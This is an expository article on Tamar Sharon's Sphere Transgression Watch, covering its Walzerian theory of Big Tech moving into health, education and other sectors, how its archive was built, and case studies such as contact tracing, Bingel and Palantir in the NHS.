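# The Sphere Transgression Watch: Tamar Sharon and Radboud University's public record of Big Tech's expansion

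## What is a sphere transgression, and how did Tamar Sharon come to track them?

The Sphere Transgression Watch (the Watch) is a public website that records how large technology companies have moved into health, education, science, law and other parts of society. Tamar Sharon, a philosopher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, launched it with her research team in April 2022. The word "transgression" implies wrongdoing. Sharon took the idea behind it from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, whose book *Spheres of Justice* (1983) sets out how a society should share out the things its members value.

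### Walzer's theory

Walzer starts from goods, which he defines broadly enough to include money, medical care, schooling, public office, honours and love. People create these goods and settle what they mean together, so the same object can be a different good in different places. Bread can be food, the body of Christ, or a way of welcoming a guest. In *Walzer and Justice*, the political theorist J. Toby Reiner (2025) explains that Walzer's argument depends mostly on the next step, which is that anyone who understands what a good means to the people who value it also understands who ought to get it and why.

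Different meanings therefore call for different standards. *Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024), the journal editorial in which Sharon's team lays out its framework, gives the main examples. Medical care should go to people who need it. In the market, goods go wherever free exchange takes them. Employers should hire on merit. In politics, all citizens have equal standing, and influence belongs to those who can persuade the rest. Medicine, the market, employment and politics are each a sphere, meaning a part of social life with its own goods and its own standard for sharing them fairly.

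Walzer's theory allows considerable inequality within each sphere. A sick person gets more care than a healthy one, a shrewd trader ends up richer than a careless one, and a persuasive candidate wins the office. Walzer objects when people use an advantage from one sphere to gain power or goods in another, which is a sphere transgression. This happens when money buys political power, when a minister gets better medical treatment than other patients, or when family ties decide who gets a good education. He calls a good dominant if its holders can command a wide range of other goods just because they hold it.

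Walzer attacks the conversion rather than unequal holdings for a practical reason. If a government gave everyone the same amount of money, people would use it differently, and some would soon have more than others again. He would rather stop money from working outside the market, so that a rich person can own a yacht but still have only one vote. As Reiner notes, Walzer is betting that talents are spread widely enough for different people to come out ahead in different spheres. He calls this result complex equality, and he calls it tyranny when the same people come out ahead in every sphere.

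One of Walzer's historical examples is George Pullman, a railway car manufacturer who built a town around his factory and tried to control his workers' lives as he controlled his machines. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1983, enjoyed such examples but thought the theory failed. He took Americans' endless disagreement over how much medical care the state owes the poor as proof that they share no "social meaning" of medicine from which a standard could follow.

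Reiner answers that Walzer relies on a commitment people share despite the dispute. Americans disagree about health insurance, but most want long lives with little pain, and Walzer derives the standard of need from that commitment. This only partly resolves the dispute, since two people can both want a long life and still disagree about who should pay for it. Sharon's use of the theory requires less agreement. Her readers need only accept that medical knowledge should guide medicine and that elected governments should answer for public policy, and few would deny either. The harder question for her is whether skill with data is now part of medical knowledge.

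### The digital sphere

Walzer wrote before the commercial internet and gave technology no sphere of its own. Stevens and colleagues add one. Its main good is digital products and expertise, which covers devices, programs, cloud services and skill in analysing data. The sphere's standard is a form of merit, so Apple or Google can fairly hold a large lead because they worked hard at their products, at least initially, and became very good at them.

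The problem starts when other parts of society go digital. Understaffed hospitals and schools, and farmers who want to reduce their ecological footprint, turn to digital tools, and the companies that provide them become welcome almost everywhere. Digital expertise becomes a dominant good, so a company's legitimate advantage in the digital sphere now gives it influence in clinics and classrooms, whose different standards it has done nothing to meet.

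The team concedes in a note that technology firms also rose through manipulative and unlawful dealings with customers, subsidies for loss-making businesses and purchases of smaller rivals. It replies that many people see the firms' success as primarily a matter of merit. That reply is weak, because people's beliefs about the success don't establish how it came about. But the argument doesn't need a much stronger one, since an advantage that a company gained unfairly in its own sphere gives it, if anything, a worse claim in other spheres. By granting that the firms earned their success, the team can treat their move into other spheres as wrong in itself, even if every company had behaved impeccably.

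The philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven (1997) and Helen Nissenbaum (2010) had already used Walzer's spheres to explain privacy. *FuturICT* (2012), a paper on the ethics of information technology, similarly describes much of what people call a violation of privacy as a wrongful transfer of personal data from one sphere to another. A patient's record that ended up with an employer would be an example. Sharon's team follows companies instead of data, and asks what those companies gain from their expertise.

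The digital may not be a sphere at all. Hospitals, courts, banks and schools all use software, much as they all use electricity, and if the digital is a layer that runs through every sphere, it is hard to say what border a company crosses. Stevens and colleagues raise this objection themselves and say that they cannot fully address it. They defend the digital sphere as a heuristic that is useful because it reveals risks that other approaches miss.

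If the digital sphere is only a heuristic, though, so is the contrast between an advantage that is legitimate inside it and illegitimate outside, and that contrast cannot support the whole moral argument. The argument can also rest on the standards of the sphere a company enters. A company that shapes medical practice without medical expertise, or public policy without answering to voters, falls short of those standards wherever it came from. Sharon argued in much this way in her first full case, four years before the editorial.

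### The contact-tracing interface

Contact tracing is the long-established practice of finding people who have been near an infected person and telling them they are at risk. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, there were too few human tracers, so governments turned to smartphone apps. *Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020) describes the technique that most European governments came to favour. Each phone sends out random numbers over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and logs the numbers it receives from nearby phones. When a user tests positive, the phones that were close by receive a warning.

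Experts disagreed about where the matching should happen. In a centralised system, such as Singapore's, phones send their data to a public authority's database, which works out whom to warn. In a decentralised system, the data stay on the phones, which do the matching. Privacy experts widely supported decentralisation because it kept sensitive data out of a central government store. Some public health officials preferred a central database because seeing the data would let them hold back warnings about contacts that carried no real risk. Bluetooth can register a phone 30 metres away or on the other side of a wall, and people who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention to them.

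Apple and Google announced a joint system on 10 April 2020, according to the 2021 review *Contact Tracing Apps*. In May they released an application programming interface (API), a set of functions in iPhones and Android phones that health authorities could use to build their own apps. In a second phase they added exposure notifications to the phones' operating systems. The interface worked only with decentralised apps. It needed no location data, it changed each phone's random number every 10 to 20 minutes, and it alerted others only if the infected user agreed.

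The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, backed the plan immediately. Marcel Salathé, who had helped to write a decentralised protocol with other European academics, called the decision to support it "a no-brainer". But Jaap-Henk Hoepman, another privacy expert, warned that a tracing function inside the operating system could later serve mass surveillance. Sharon sets that disagreement aside. She assumes, for the sake of argument, that the companies got privacy exactly right, and asks what else the public gave up.

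In the sphere of health, her answer is expertise. Human contact tracers ask where two people met, what they were doing and for how long. They win the trust of the people they call, which makes those people more likely to follow the advice to stay at home, and they find out whether someone in quarantine has food. An app does hardly any of this. Sharon fears that this expertise will be displaced once engineers decide how tracing is done, because people outside a profession often cannot see the knowledge in its routines.

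The companies also gained power in politics, where authority should come from democratic accountability. French officials working on a centralised app asked for a workaround, and the companies refused. A representative of the Latvian government described talks that ran "into a Silicon Valley-built brick wall". Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025) add in *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* that Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom had to redesign centralised apps to work with the interface. *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps*, another 2021 review, notes that the companies also controlled which apps could use the interface and for how long in a given region.

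Still, Kraaijeveld and Sharon's word "dictating" fits some countries better than others. Health authorities supplied the apps and the servers, and the decentralised model had strong European backing. Academics had designed a version of it, activists had campaigned for it, and the European Parliament had called for it. Where a government already favoured that model, Apple and Google enforced a choice that others had argued for in public. France supports Sharon's argument better, because its government had chosen a centralised system and could keep it only by openly confronting two companies that French voters could not remove.

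### What other critics miss

The interface is Sharon's best evidence against centering the debate on privacy. A regulator who considers only whether a company protects personal data has little reason to stop one that does. Sharon also suggests that good privacy protection can help a company enter a new sphere, because it answers the one objection that everybody was ready to make. Stevens and colleagues write more generally that Big Tech expansionism, their term for the move of large technology companies into sectors where they did not traditionally work, often complies with data protection law.

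Critics of market and platform power take a wider view, asking who owns the infrastructure, who profits from the data and who can no longer do without the supplier. Stevens and colleagues value this work but think it leaves things out. Digitalisation changes a practice even when nobody sells anything. Digital patient records, for example, made doctors collect different information and reorganised their work, whether or not the data was used commercially. Demand also matters, because hospitals, schools and ministries often seek the companies out, as much for their skills as for their capital. And some of the companies' influence has little to do with platforms. Google awards the title of "Reference School" to schools that make outstanding use of its products, and trains teachers to use them, which gives it influence over how pupils learn.

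The contact-tracing case supports Sharon less well against this second group of critics. Apple and Google could turn France down because they run the world's two most important mobile operating systems, and a critic of platform power would start with that fact. Sharon mentions it too, but her contribution is to describe the harm differently. If a competition authority broke up the duopoly, smaller firms could take over the work, and engineers would still be settling questions that belong to epidemiologists and elected governments.

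### From the "Googlization of health" to the Watch

Sharon came to these questions through medicine. She studied history and political theory and took a doctorate in interdisciplinary studies in 2011, according to her staff page, Radboud University's *Prof. T. Sharon (Tamar)*. She then worked on human enhancement and on self-tracking, which means measuring one's own body with digital devices, and held positions at Maastricht University. At Radboud she co-directs iHub, the Interdisciplinary Hub for Digitalization and Society. From 2016 she wrote about the "Googlization of health", her term for the arrival of consumer technology companies in medical research and care. Apple had made ResearchKit, software that lets researchers run clinical studies through the iPhone. Verily, the life sciences company of Google's parent Alphabet, was working with universities and drug makers.

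In *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, Sharon (2021) explains why she found it too simple to say, as many critics did, that the market was invading medicine. She looked at how people justified the new partnerships and found that they seldom appealed to market values. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, spoke of "democratizing" health data, and Verily's chief medical officer talked about helping clinicians manage a coming wave of data. Sharon allows that such talk can hide a profit motive. But doctors and scientists outside the companies used the same arguments, and she thinks these arguments help shape what the companies build.

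She sorted them using the work of the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who had catalogued the ideas of the common good that people appeal to in a dispute, including civic equality, industrial efficiency and family tradition. Their catalogue treats all these ideas as equally worthy and offers no way to tell when one is out of place, so she used Walzer's theory for that. Because she distinguished many spheres, rather than only the market and everything else as the usual critique did, Sharon could name the danger that worried her most, a "new industrial tyranny" in which skill with data confers power over medicine and politics.

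She wrote both articles during Digital Good, the project she led from 2019 to 2024 with a European Research Council grant. The team lists its case studies in *The Digital Disruption of Health Research and the Common Good*, a report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. Besides contact tracing and ResearchKit, they include a Parkinson's disease study by Verily and Radboud's university medical centre, work by Verily and Apple on digital signs of the same disease, and the role of companies such as Microsoft and Huawei in shaping EU rules on health data.

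These cases all concern health, and the team first thought of sphere transgressions as a way to study health. It then found that the idea could also apply to schools, transport, the media and city planning, and the Watch covered these areas from the start. Radboud University announced the Watch in *New digital tool reveals spheres of influence of big tech companies*, giving the example of Microsoft, which began as a software company and now takes part in many kinds of healthcare projects.

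Sharon developed the framework and the Watch with colleagues. According to the contribution statement in the 2024 editorial, she conceived the idea of sphere transgressions and supervised the project. Marthe Stevens, who studies the ethics of new technology in healthcare and education at iHub, expanded the theory with her while they were developing the Watch. Stevens is also the tool's first author and organised the academic workshops around its launch. Steven Kraaijeveld later added to the theory through a close analysis of Walzer's book. The Watch lists Andrew Hoffman and Lotje Siffels as the other members of the research team, Bernard van Gastel and Omar Javed as having made the website possible, and Giacomo Figà Talamanca, Marjolein Lanzing and Maciej Kaczmarek as substantial contributors.

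## How does the Watch collect and sort what companies do?

According to a short text on the Sphere Transgression Watch's front page, the companies' moves into new spheres may do some good, but may also reshape those spheres, and society, in dangerous ways. Visitors then scroll through a timeline that shows the companies' presence in each sphere growing over the years. Clicking on a sphere, such as education, opens an archive of newspaper articles, blog posts and pages from company websites. Each entry in the archive consists of one company initiative and its source. In *Thinking beyond privacy*, an interview that followed a talk by Sharon in May 2022, Riemens adds that visitors can also pick one company, such as the data analysis company Palantir, and follow it across the spheres.

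### Companies and spheres

The launch notice from Radboud University names nine companies: Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, Palantir, IBM, Meta, Alphabet and 23andMe. Alphabet includes Google, Verily and X, a laboratory for experimental projects, and Amazon includes its cloud business, AWS. 23andMe, which sells DNA tests to consumers, is the odd one out. It is hard to describe as a company that won its advantage in the digital sphere and then moved into health, because it dealt in genetic information from the start. The team's background in medicine may explain its inclusion better than the theory does.

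The team's accounts differ on how many companies the Watch tracks. In a section about their work on the site, Stevens, Sharon and Bernard van Gastel write that it tracks eight companies, without naming them. The section is part of *In/visibilities in Data Studies*, a chapter by Fahimi, Falk and colleagues. The team's CORDIS report for the year to June 2024 again gives the number as nine. Neither text explains the difference. It matters mostly for comparing companies, since one that the team added late or dropped early would have a shorter record than the rest.

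The list of spheres is even less fixed. The launch notice mentions healthcare, education, culture and politics, and the front page adds news provision and urban planning. On CORDIS, the team lists health and medicine, education, public administration, agriculture, science, law and politics, "and others". In their 2024 editorial, Stevens and colleagues also give examples from finance, transport and humanitarian aid, and say that the Watch documents the companies' reach across sectors. The table below draws on those examples and follows the editorial's grouping, which may differ from the website's.

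| Sector | Company | Initiative | Year of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Microsoft | Management of electronic health records | 2022 |
| Education | Alphabet | Google Classroom, an online learning platform | 2014 |
| News | Meta | Facebook News | 2021 |
| Transport | IBM | The Mayflower, a ship that sails itself | 2022 |
| Public administration | Apple | Arizona driver's licences on the iPhone | 2022 |
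| Agriculture | Alphabet | Mineral, a project in "computational agriculture" | 2020 |
| Finance | Apple | Apple Card, a credit card | 2019 |
| Law | Palantir | Software behind Hence, a service for buying legal work | 2022 |
| Humanitarian aid | Palantir | Partnership with the UN World Food Programme | 2019 |

### Gathering the material

The team had to collect all this itself because no public archive of the companies' initiatives existed. Stevens, Sharon and van Gastel decided that the best sources were articles, blogs and web pages in which people present, promote or reflect on the companies' innovations.

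Another section of Fahimi and colleagues' chapter gives an idea of what a compulsory register would have offered. American law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports as a dataset called Open Payments. Lindsay Poirier and Quinn White interviewed people who had prepared its rules, and who repeatedly mentioned how long they had spent "arguing over bagels". These officials had to decide whether a company whose sales representative left a tray of bagels at a medical practice must record every doctor who took one. They settled on dividing the cost by the number of people who ate. They also had to decide which recipients to cover, and until 2020 companies could leave out payments to nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

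So the makers of a register still have to decide what counts. But a register obliges companies to report things they would rather keep quiet. Sharon's team cannot require that, so it can record only what a company or a journalist has chosen to publish.

### Why the spheres come first

Much of what the team found was publicity. Stevens, Sharon and van Gastel worried that if they simply listed these cheerful announcements, readers could think the site was celebrating Big Tech's inventiveness. They wanted people to see a threat, so they had to decide what the picture should emphasize.

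The team made two drawings, one with the companies at the centre, reaching out into society, and one that started from the spheres and showed the companies pushing their way in. It chose the second, and added growth over time, to show how far the phenomenon had gone in several parts of society at once. A drawing of one company branching out into ten sectors could also be mistaken for a page of its annual report. Starting from the spheres also suits Walzer's theory, in which each sphere is judged by its own standard.

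The colours serve the same aim. Fahimi and colleagues report that the team chose red, black and white because they suggest risk and harm, and rejected green and blue as too reassuring. As a result, visitors see a verdict before they have read any of the evidence, and a modest pilot project looks as alarming as a national contract. Judging whether an entry deserves that alarm takes argument. Still, a plain layout would not have been neutral either, because many of the texts behind it came from the companies' own publicity. The team is at least open about its choice, and anyone who distrusts the red can click through to the sources.

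### Filing an initiative

The programmers asked how many spheres the website should have, whether one initiative could belong to several, and whether some initiatives mattered more than others. The theory had not answered these questions, and the philosophers found them difficult because a database needs fixed fields, while they thought of a sphere as a heuristic that a researcher can define broadly or narrowly depending on the purpose.

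An example from Alphabet shows how hard it can be to sort an initiative by sector. In August 2020 Verily announced a subsidiary, Coefficient Insurance, backed by the commercial insurance unit of the Swiss Re Group, as Bloomberg reported in Fortune's *Alphabet's Verily plans to use big data to help employers predict health insurance costs* (2020). It would sell stop-loss insurance, which protects employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves against unexpectedly high costs. The subsidiary could go under health or finance, however the Watch itself classifies it. In their editorial, Stevens and colleagues mention it among the health initiatives and use Apple's credit card as their example for finance.

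Whether Verily's insurance business is filed under health or finance affects what a critic would ask about it. In health, where care should follow need, the worry is that better predictions would make insurance more expensive for employers with sick workers. In finance, Verily's skill with data looks like a strength, because insurers are supposed to predict costs and set prices accordingly. Filing the company under both would allow for both views, but anyone who added up the entries across spheres would count it twice. ResearchKit, Apple's software for clinical studies, raises the same problem because it could be filed under health or science.

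The programmers' question about importance is just as hard to answer. Google Classroom, a platform for everyday teaching, and the Mayflower, a single experimental ship, would each make one entry. Unless the team weights its entries, their number is a poor measure of a company's influence.

Stevens, Sharon and van Gastel report that the philosophers defined some concepts for the website, but don't say how they defined them. The philosophers also asked for a tool they could alter later, for instance by renaming a sphere if its name caused problems. This was sensible for a theory still being developed, but it makes the archive harder to use as a dataset. A researcher who counts the entries in one year and again two years later has to check that the categories haven't changed. Renaming a sphere wouldn't affect the counts, but if the team divided health into medical care and medical research,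 the number of entries under health would fall even if no company had left.

Looking back, Fahimi and colleagues are glad that the programmers pressed them, because it made them think through the consequences of their theoretical choices earlier. Stevens and Sharon returned to the subject with Lotje Siffels in a 2024 Dutch article in *KWALON* (volume 29, issue 3). They write that the theory guided which data they selected and how the interface framed it, and that building the database in turn refined the theory.

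### Outside contributors

In its launch notice, the team said the data were not yet complete and invited other researchers to email information about the nine companies. In her interview with Riemens, Sharon called the Watch a "living tool" and said she hoped many people would add to it, so that it would become more accurate and could serve as a public archive.

Visitors can also propose new entries through a form on Sphere Transgression Watch's *Contact us* page, and the team promises to add the information to the tool. Because the team adds entries itself, it has a chance to catch mistakes, but the archive can grow only as fast as a small group of academics can work through the submissions.

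The wording of the invitation may affect what people send. The team asks for "other instances of sphere transgressions" and uses the same phrase on Sphere Transgression Watch's *About us* page. A contributor who knows of a company project that seems harmless, or that a hospital ended after a year, might reasonably conclude that the team doesn't want it. A request for every initiative by the nine companies, good or bad, would probably produce a different collection.

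### What the archive misses

Three years after the launch, the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, faced the same shortage of data when it made a visual overview of dependence on Big Tech in Dutch education, science, healthcare, government and news media. Its *Verantwoording Praatplaat Digitale afhankelijkheid in beeld* (2025) describes limited research and few recent figures on how much public bodies use these companies' services. The institute therefore gathered warning signs from the press, supported them where it could with interviews and academic studies, and stated that a complete overview would require different research.

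The institute's list of sources includes several stories that no company would have announced. In August 2023, the investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that the medical industry was putting sensitive patient data in Amazon's cloud without the patients' knowledge. In May 2025, the public broadcaster NOS reported that the Dutch government relied on American clouds far more than people had known. The archive depends on published material, so it can record such cases only after someone reports them, and everyday dependence on rented servers and software rarely makes the news.

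Public contracts would fill part of this gap. In the same chapter by Fahimi and colleagues, Evan Light and Ellouise McGeachey describe how they track surveillance technology in Canada. They follow the websites where public bodies ask for bids, and they use a law that lets anyone request federal documents for five dollars. The federal government must also disclose its contracts above $10,000. Through these sources, they found federal agencies, including the national police, buying equipment for hacking mobile phones. The method is slow and would miss products that a company gives away, but it reveals purchases that neither the buyer nor the seller has advertised.

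Coverage also depends on who compiles the record. The team works mainly on health, and Riemens found the "googlization" of health clearly visible in the tool. That visibility surely reflects both what the companies have done and what the team reads, and the archive offers no way to separate the two. If health had three times as many entries as law, companies would not necessarily be three times as active there. Language may also affect coverage. Stevens and colleagues illustrate the companies' global reach with examples from South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Asian charities, all of them from English-language outlets.

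The timeline grows when a company does something new, but also when someone finds an older initiative. If the team places entries by the date of the initiative, a busy month of research could make 2016 look more crowded. If the team stopped adding entries, the most recent years would look quiet however much the companies were doing, and this error is easier to overlook.

A record of companies entering new sectors also doesn't show when they leave. According to the credit rating agency KBRA (2025), Verily announced on 6 February 2025 that it was selling its insurance subsidiary, by then named Granular. The buyer was the health insurer Elevance Health, and NBC Miami's *Alphabet's Verily to sell Granular insurance business to Elevance Health* describes the sale as Verily's exit from the insurance business. An archive with an entry for the subsidiary's 2020 launch would need a second entry for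 the sale, or its timeline would still show Alphabet in insurance.

### The site today

The Watch still invites additions, and so does iHub's *Sphere Transgression Watch* page, which describes it as an open data tool for research and for raising public awareness. Neither that page nor the Watch's front page gives the number of entries or the date of the latest one. The June 2024 editorial cites company moves as late as September 2023, among them Huawei's work on digital payments in Saudi Arabia, so the team was evidently still following the news more than a year after the launch. This doesn't prove that it added those moves to the archive. Digital Good ended in 2024, and a hand-compiled archive is likely to grow more slowly once its grant runs out.

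The team appears to have published no full list of companies since the launch notice, which came out seven months before ChatGPT. The list in that notice includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Some of OpenAI's work could still enter the archive under the name of Microsoft, which builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Rathenau Instituut's 2025 overview also leaves out both companies, covering only Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Adding OpenAI to the Watch's list would bring in its announced partnerships, but much of its spread has happened without partnerships. In December 2023, according to a news report the institute cites, most Dutch municipalities were using ChatGPT, and nearly half did not know what their employees were doing with it.

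## Does a company's entry into a sector show that something is wrong?

The Watch team describes the companies' moves in two ways that are hard to reconcile. On the front page, it writes that sphere transgressions "may be beneficial", though they may also be dangerous. The team is harsher on the page that explains the theory, where it writes that the companies turn legitimate advantages into "(illegitimate)" ones and that transgressions lead to "unjust and tyrannical societies".

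Both descriptions can be true of the same case, because people sometimes do good with power they have no right to. Kraaijeveld and Sharon give the example of Alphabet's work on Parkinson's disease, which includes new hardware and software and more than $1 billion for research. Sergey Brin, a former head of Alphabet, has said he took an interest because a rare form of the disease runs in his family. Patients may well benefit, but his family history helped determine which disease gets money, and neither doctors nor voters had a say.

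If every transgression is unjust, though, every case in the archive has already been judged unjust, and readers can only ask how much good came with the injustice. Sharon has also used the word more loosely, to mean a move into another sphere that nobody has judged yet. In her 2021 article on the Googlization of health, she asks which transgressions are detrimental and which "can be beneficial and lead to ethical innovation". She also asks which merely help a sphere to realise its own values and which crowd those values out.

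### From activity to injustice

A typical entry in the Watch shows that a company is active in a sector. To establish an injustice, a critic also has to show that the company's advantage came from outside the sector, that this advantage gives it power inside the sector, and that it lacks the expertise or accountability the sector requires.

It is usually easy to show where a company's advantage came from. Apple, for example, was good at making phones long before it was involved in clinical studies. The genetics company 23andMe is an exception.

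Power is harder to show. Stevens and colleagues call a company's new power illegitimate when the company has used its old advantage to gain "a dominant position" in another sphere. Selling a product there isn't enough. The Mayflower, for example, hardly gives IBM influence over how shipping works. A supplier gains such influence when its customers can no longer leave, or when it decides, through its designs, questions that professionals used to decide.

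Stevens and colleagues write only that the companies "do not necessarily have" the medical, legal, journalistic or pedagogical knowledge that a sector needs. They are right to be cautious, because a rich company can hire people who have it. *A scoping review of ethical aspects of public-private partnerships in digital health* reports that large technology companies recruit from top public organisations, and that this brain drain makes public healthcare more dependent on industry. A company that gains medical expertise this way could therefore weaken the health sector. Accountability is the more lasting problem, because a doctor who moves to Alphabet still has the medical knowledge but now answers to the company.

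France's dispute with Apple and Google over contact tracing meets all these conditions, but few entries come with that much evidence.

Sharon has herself made a weaker claim. According to a panel summary by the Institute for Advanced Study at the University of Amsterdam, she argued that identifying a transgression should at least act as a "red flag" that calls for deeper investigation. Treating the entries as red flags is the most defensible way to read the archive, because it fits the cautious wording on the front page and because a press release or a newspaper article is enough to justify a closer look.

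The drawback is that the Watch flags everything the nine companies do outside their original business. It flags the Mayflower as well as the contact-tracing interface, so an investigator learns where to look but not which case to take first. Radboud University's *Digital Good*, a page of results from the project behind the Watch, lists three risks to look for: the public sector may hand over its data without fair compensation, the companies may gradually reshape a sector to suit their own interests, and the sector may come to depend on them for its basic work. Entry alone doesn't show that any of these has happened, but an investigator can check for each by reading the contracts and talking to the staff.

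### ResearchKit, Bingel and Palantir

Several scholars made such checks for a 2024 special issue of the journal *Information, Communication & Society*, which contains eight articles and a commentary. Nearly all the contributors had taken part in workshops the team held around the Watch's launch, so they are mostly sympathetic readers, but some still reported results that complicate the theory.

One of them was Marthe Stevens, the Watch's first author. For *Sphere transgressions in medical research* (2024), she interviewed medical researchers in the Netherlands and the United States who used Apple's ResearchKit. Under Sharon's theory, one would look for Apple's values spreading into medical research, but Stevens warns that the theory risks a simplistic picture in which Big Tech colonises a passive field. The researchers she met were not passive, and she describes some of their responses as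 "making do" rather than as a welcome or a refusal. She takes the phrase from the French scholar Michel de Certeau, who studied how people with little power adapt what others have designed to their own purposes.

This counts against the idea that entry amounts to conquest. But people who make do are working within limits set by someone else, so the finding also suggests that Apple has some power over how they work. It doesn't show how much power Apple has over medical research as a whole, because Stevens spoke to people who used ResearchKit, and researchers who never adopted it may have lost nothing by staying away. She concludes that the researchers' workarounds reveal what they need, and that anyone who wants to strengthen medical research could start with those needs.

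In *Transgressing local, national, global spheres* (2023), Kerssens and van Dijck trace the companies that own and run Bingel, a program on which Dutch primary school pupils practise maths and language. Its publisher, Malmberg, has made Dutch schoolbooks since 1886 and has belonged to the Finnish group Sanoma since 2004. Bingel's adaptive software picks exercises to suit each child's progress. Such software works better with data from more pupils, so it draws on hundreds of schools instead of a single class. When Malmberg launched Bingel in 2019, teachers saw only a familiar publisher, but the adaptive technology came from Knewton, an American company with 40 million users, which in turn relied on Amazon's cloud.

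Amazon had therefore reached the classroom without visibly moving into it. Kerssens and van Dijck show convincingly that schools using Bingel relied on companies they had not chosen and probably did not know about. Kerssens and van Dijck deliberately put less weight on how such software changes teaching, which other researchers had studied, so their work on Bingel is better evidence that schools depend on these companies than that children learn differently.

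Some of that dependence was reversible. In 2021 Malmberg announced that it would phase out Knewton and use technology developed by its parent company. Dependence on cloud hosting is harder to end, because home-grown software also needs servers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that market. "Dependence on Big Tech" can mean very different things for the same product, depending on whether a critic is referring to the software or the servers it runs on.

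Kerssens and van Dijck also stretch the concept of sphere transgression. They draw borders between the public sector and the market, and between the local and the global. Sharon had rejected the idea of a market invading everything else as too simple, and Walzer's spheres are not places. This does little harm to their study, because the facts about who owns and runs Bingel don't depend on the theory. But if the term comes to cover any commercial expansion that a critic dislikes, it will explain less.

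A company's past matters most in the case of Palantir, which made its name in security and moved into health during the COVID-19 pandemic, with software for monitoring the spread of the virus. In 2019 human rights organisations had severely criticised its role in Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that arrests and deports migrants. Marjolein Lanzing, a contributor to the Watch, argues in *Traveling technology and perverted logics* (2024) that critics who talk only about data protection miss most of the danger. She warns that the public may get nothing in return, that Palantir may become dominant, and that health services may come to depend on it. The same might be true of other technology companies, but she thinks Palantir might be "particularly pernicious", because its technology has served a politics of exclusion and could bring that way of thinking into health.

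The worry about public returns has some support. Kraaijeveld and Sharon report that during the pandemic Britain's National Health Service (NHS) let Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir use its data to train AI models, in exchange for data analysis. At least originally, the companies had property rights to the models, so the NHS would have had to pay to use tools trained on its own data.

It is harder to establish whether an institution that adopts a company's software also adopts its way of thinking. In an article for Cost of Living, Chris Till (2024) makes an argument much like Lanzing's about a later NHS contract, under which Palantir provides a platform to connect the service's data systems. Some of Palantir's earliest contracts were with American intelligence services, and its software marked people as risky largely because of whom they knew. Till fears that the NHS will start to turn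 risks in the system into profiles of individuals in the same way. He is less worried by other objections. Private contracts are common in the NHS, whose digital arm had awarded at least 101 in a year. He thinks Palantir is unlikely to exploit patient data commercially, and that existing procedures could in principle be adapted to handle the privacy risks.

Till sees the same predictive logic in Palantir's first work for the NHS, a store of COVID-19 data, but that example supports the opposite conclusion. The NHS wanted the data store to help it send extra resources to emerging hot spots and critical equipment to the places with the greatest need, and need is the standard that Walzer sets for medicine. A company from the security business can evidently help a health service meet its own standard. A critic who believes that Palantir brought its old habits with it has to show them in the way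 the NHS treats patients. The evidence does support Lanzing's conclusion that Palantir's history at the very least warrants special vigilance.

### Other kinds of crossing

If entering another sphere were wrong in itself, it would be wrong for everybody. Ortolani tests this idea on the law in his contribution to the special issue, which Stevens and colleagues summarise. Technology companies have moved into settling disputes by running online platforms for it. Legal expertise and legal values have also moved into technology companies. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He calls this a "counter-transgression" and asks whether some transgressions have good effects.

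The Oversight Board is an awkward example, because Facebook created it and may have hoped to gain some of the law's respectability. But if it works as intended, lawyers use an advantage they gained elsewhere to exercise some power over a technology company, and few people would call that tyranny. Decisions about what people may say call for legal reasoning, and the company had previously made them with little outside review. The example therefore supports basing the charge of injustice on a lack of expertise and accountability rather than on the crossing itself.

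A company can also hold worrying power without having clearly moved in from another sector. López Solano and Castañeda use the case of IDEMIA, a French security company, to ask how and when transgressions between the public and private sectors are possible. Colombia's national civic registry uses IDEMIA's privately owned infrastructure to identify people and verify their identities. Unlike Apple or Google, IDEMIA specializes in identification, so it is hard to say that its advantage came from an unrelated sphere. Its accountability is still a serious question, because people need to prove who they are to exercise many of their rights, and Colombians have no vote on how the company runs its systems.

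A critic who looks only for newcomers would miss such a contractor. Walzer's standards also depend on what a particular society's members believe, so what a state may leave to a private company could differ from one country to another. Scholars who developed their ideas largely around European health cases cannot settle in advance where that limit lies in Colombia.

### Companies by invitation

Malmberg was losing ground to start-ups such as Snappet, which had brought adaptive learning to Dutch schools in 2012, and it lacked the expertise to build a rival system itself. So it pushed Sanoma to find a partner, and in 2014 Sanoma signed a contract with Knewton. The Watch's timeline doesn't show such requests, and visitors would have to open the sources to learn which companies were invited.

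The team acknowledges that there is demand for the companies' technology, and Stevens and colleagues want researchers to study those who ask for it as closely as those who supply it. Governments, for instance, turn to private companies partly because of a widespread view that the public sector is bad at digitalisation. Radboud University lists among the project's main findings that it is "too simple" to blame only the companies' influence and pursuit of profit. The project also blames technosolutionism, the belief that complex social problems have simple technological solutions.

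A company can be in the wrong even if it was invited. Walzer objects to a politician selling a vote even though buyer and seller both agree to the deal, and a ministry could similarly hand over a decision that it had no right to give away. But an invitation changes what a critic has to prove. If an elected government chooses a company, sets the terms and can end the contract, voters know whom to hold responsible. The French government had no such control over Apple and Google.

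*A scoping review of ethical aspects of public-private partnerships in digital health* points out that companies need public datasets and medical expertise, which may also give the public partner some negotiating power. The review cites Lanzing and colleagues, who describe a "push and pull" between industry and the public sector that regulates it. This description fits the NHS or a large university hospital better than a village school.

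Bargaining power is of little use to an institution that cannot supervise what it buys. From two case studies, Oldenhof, Kersing and van Zoonen describe an "institutional void" in digital welfare states, where legal, ethical and quality procedures cannot deal with the problems that digital systems cause. They argue that sphere transgressions then make citizens more vulnerable, and they urge closer attention to "soft signals" of trouble. Wehrens, Wallenburg and Oldenhof discuss another way to find trouble early, in which social scientists join the consortia that develop healthcare technology and can study transgressions as they happen. These researchers see negotiations that never appear in press releases, but they depend on the cooperation of the people they study.

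### Benefit and harm

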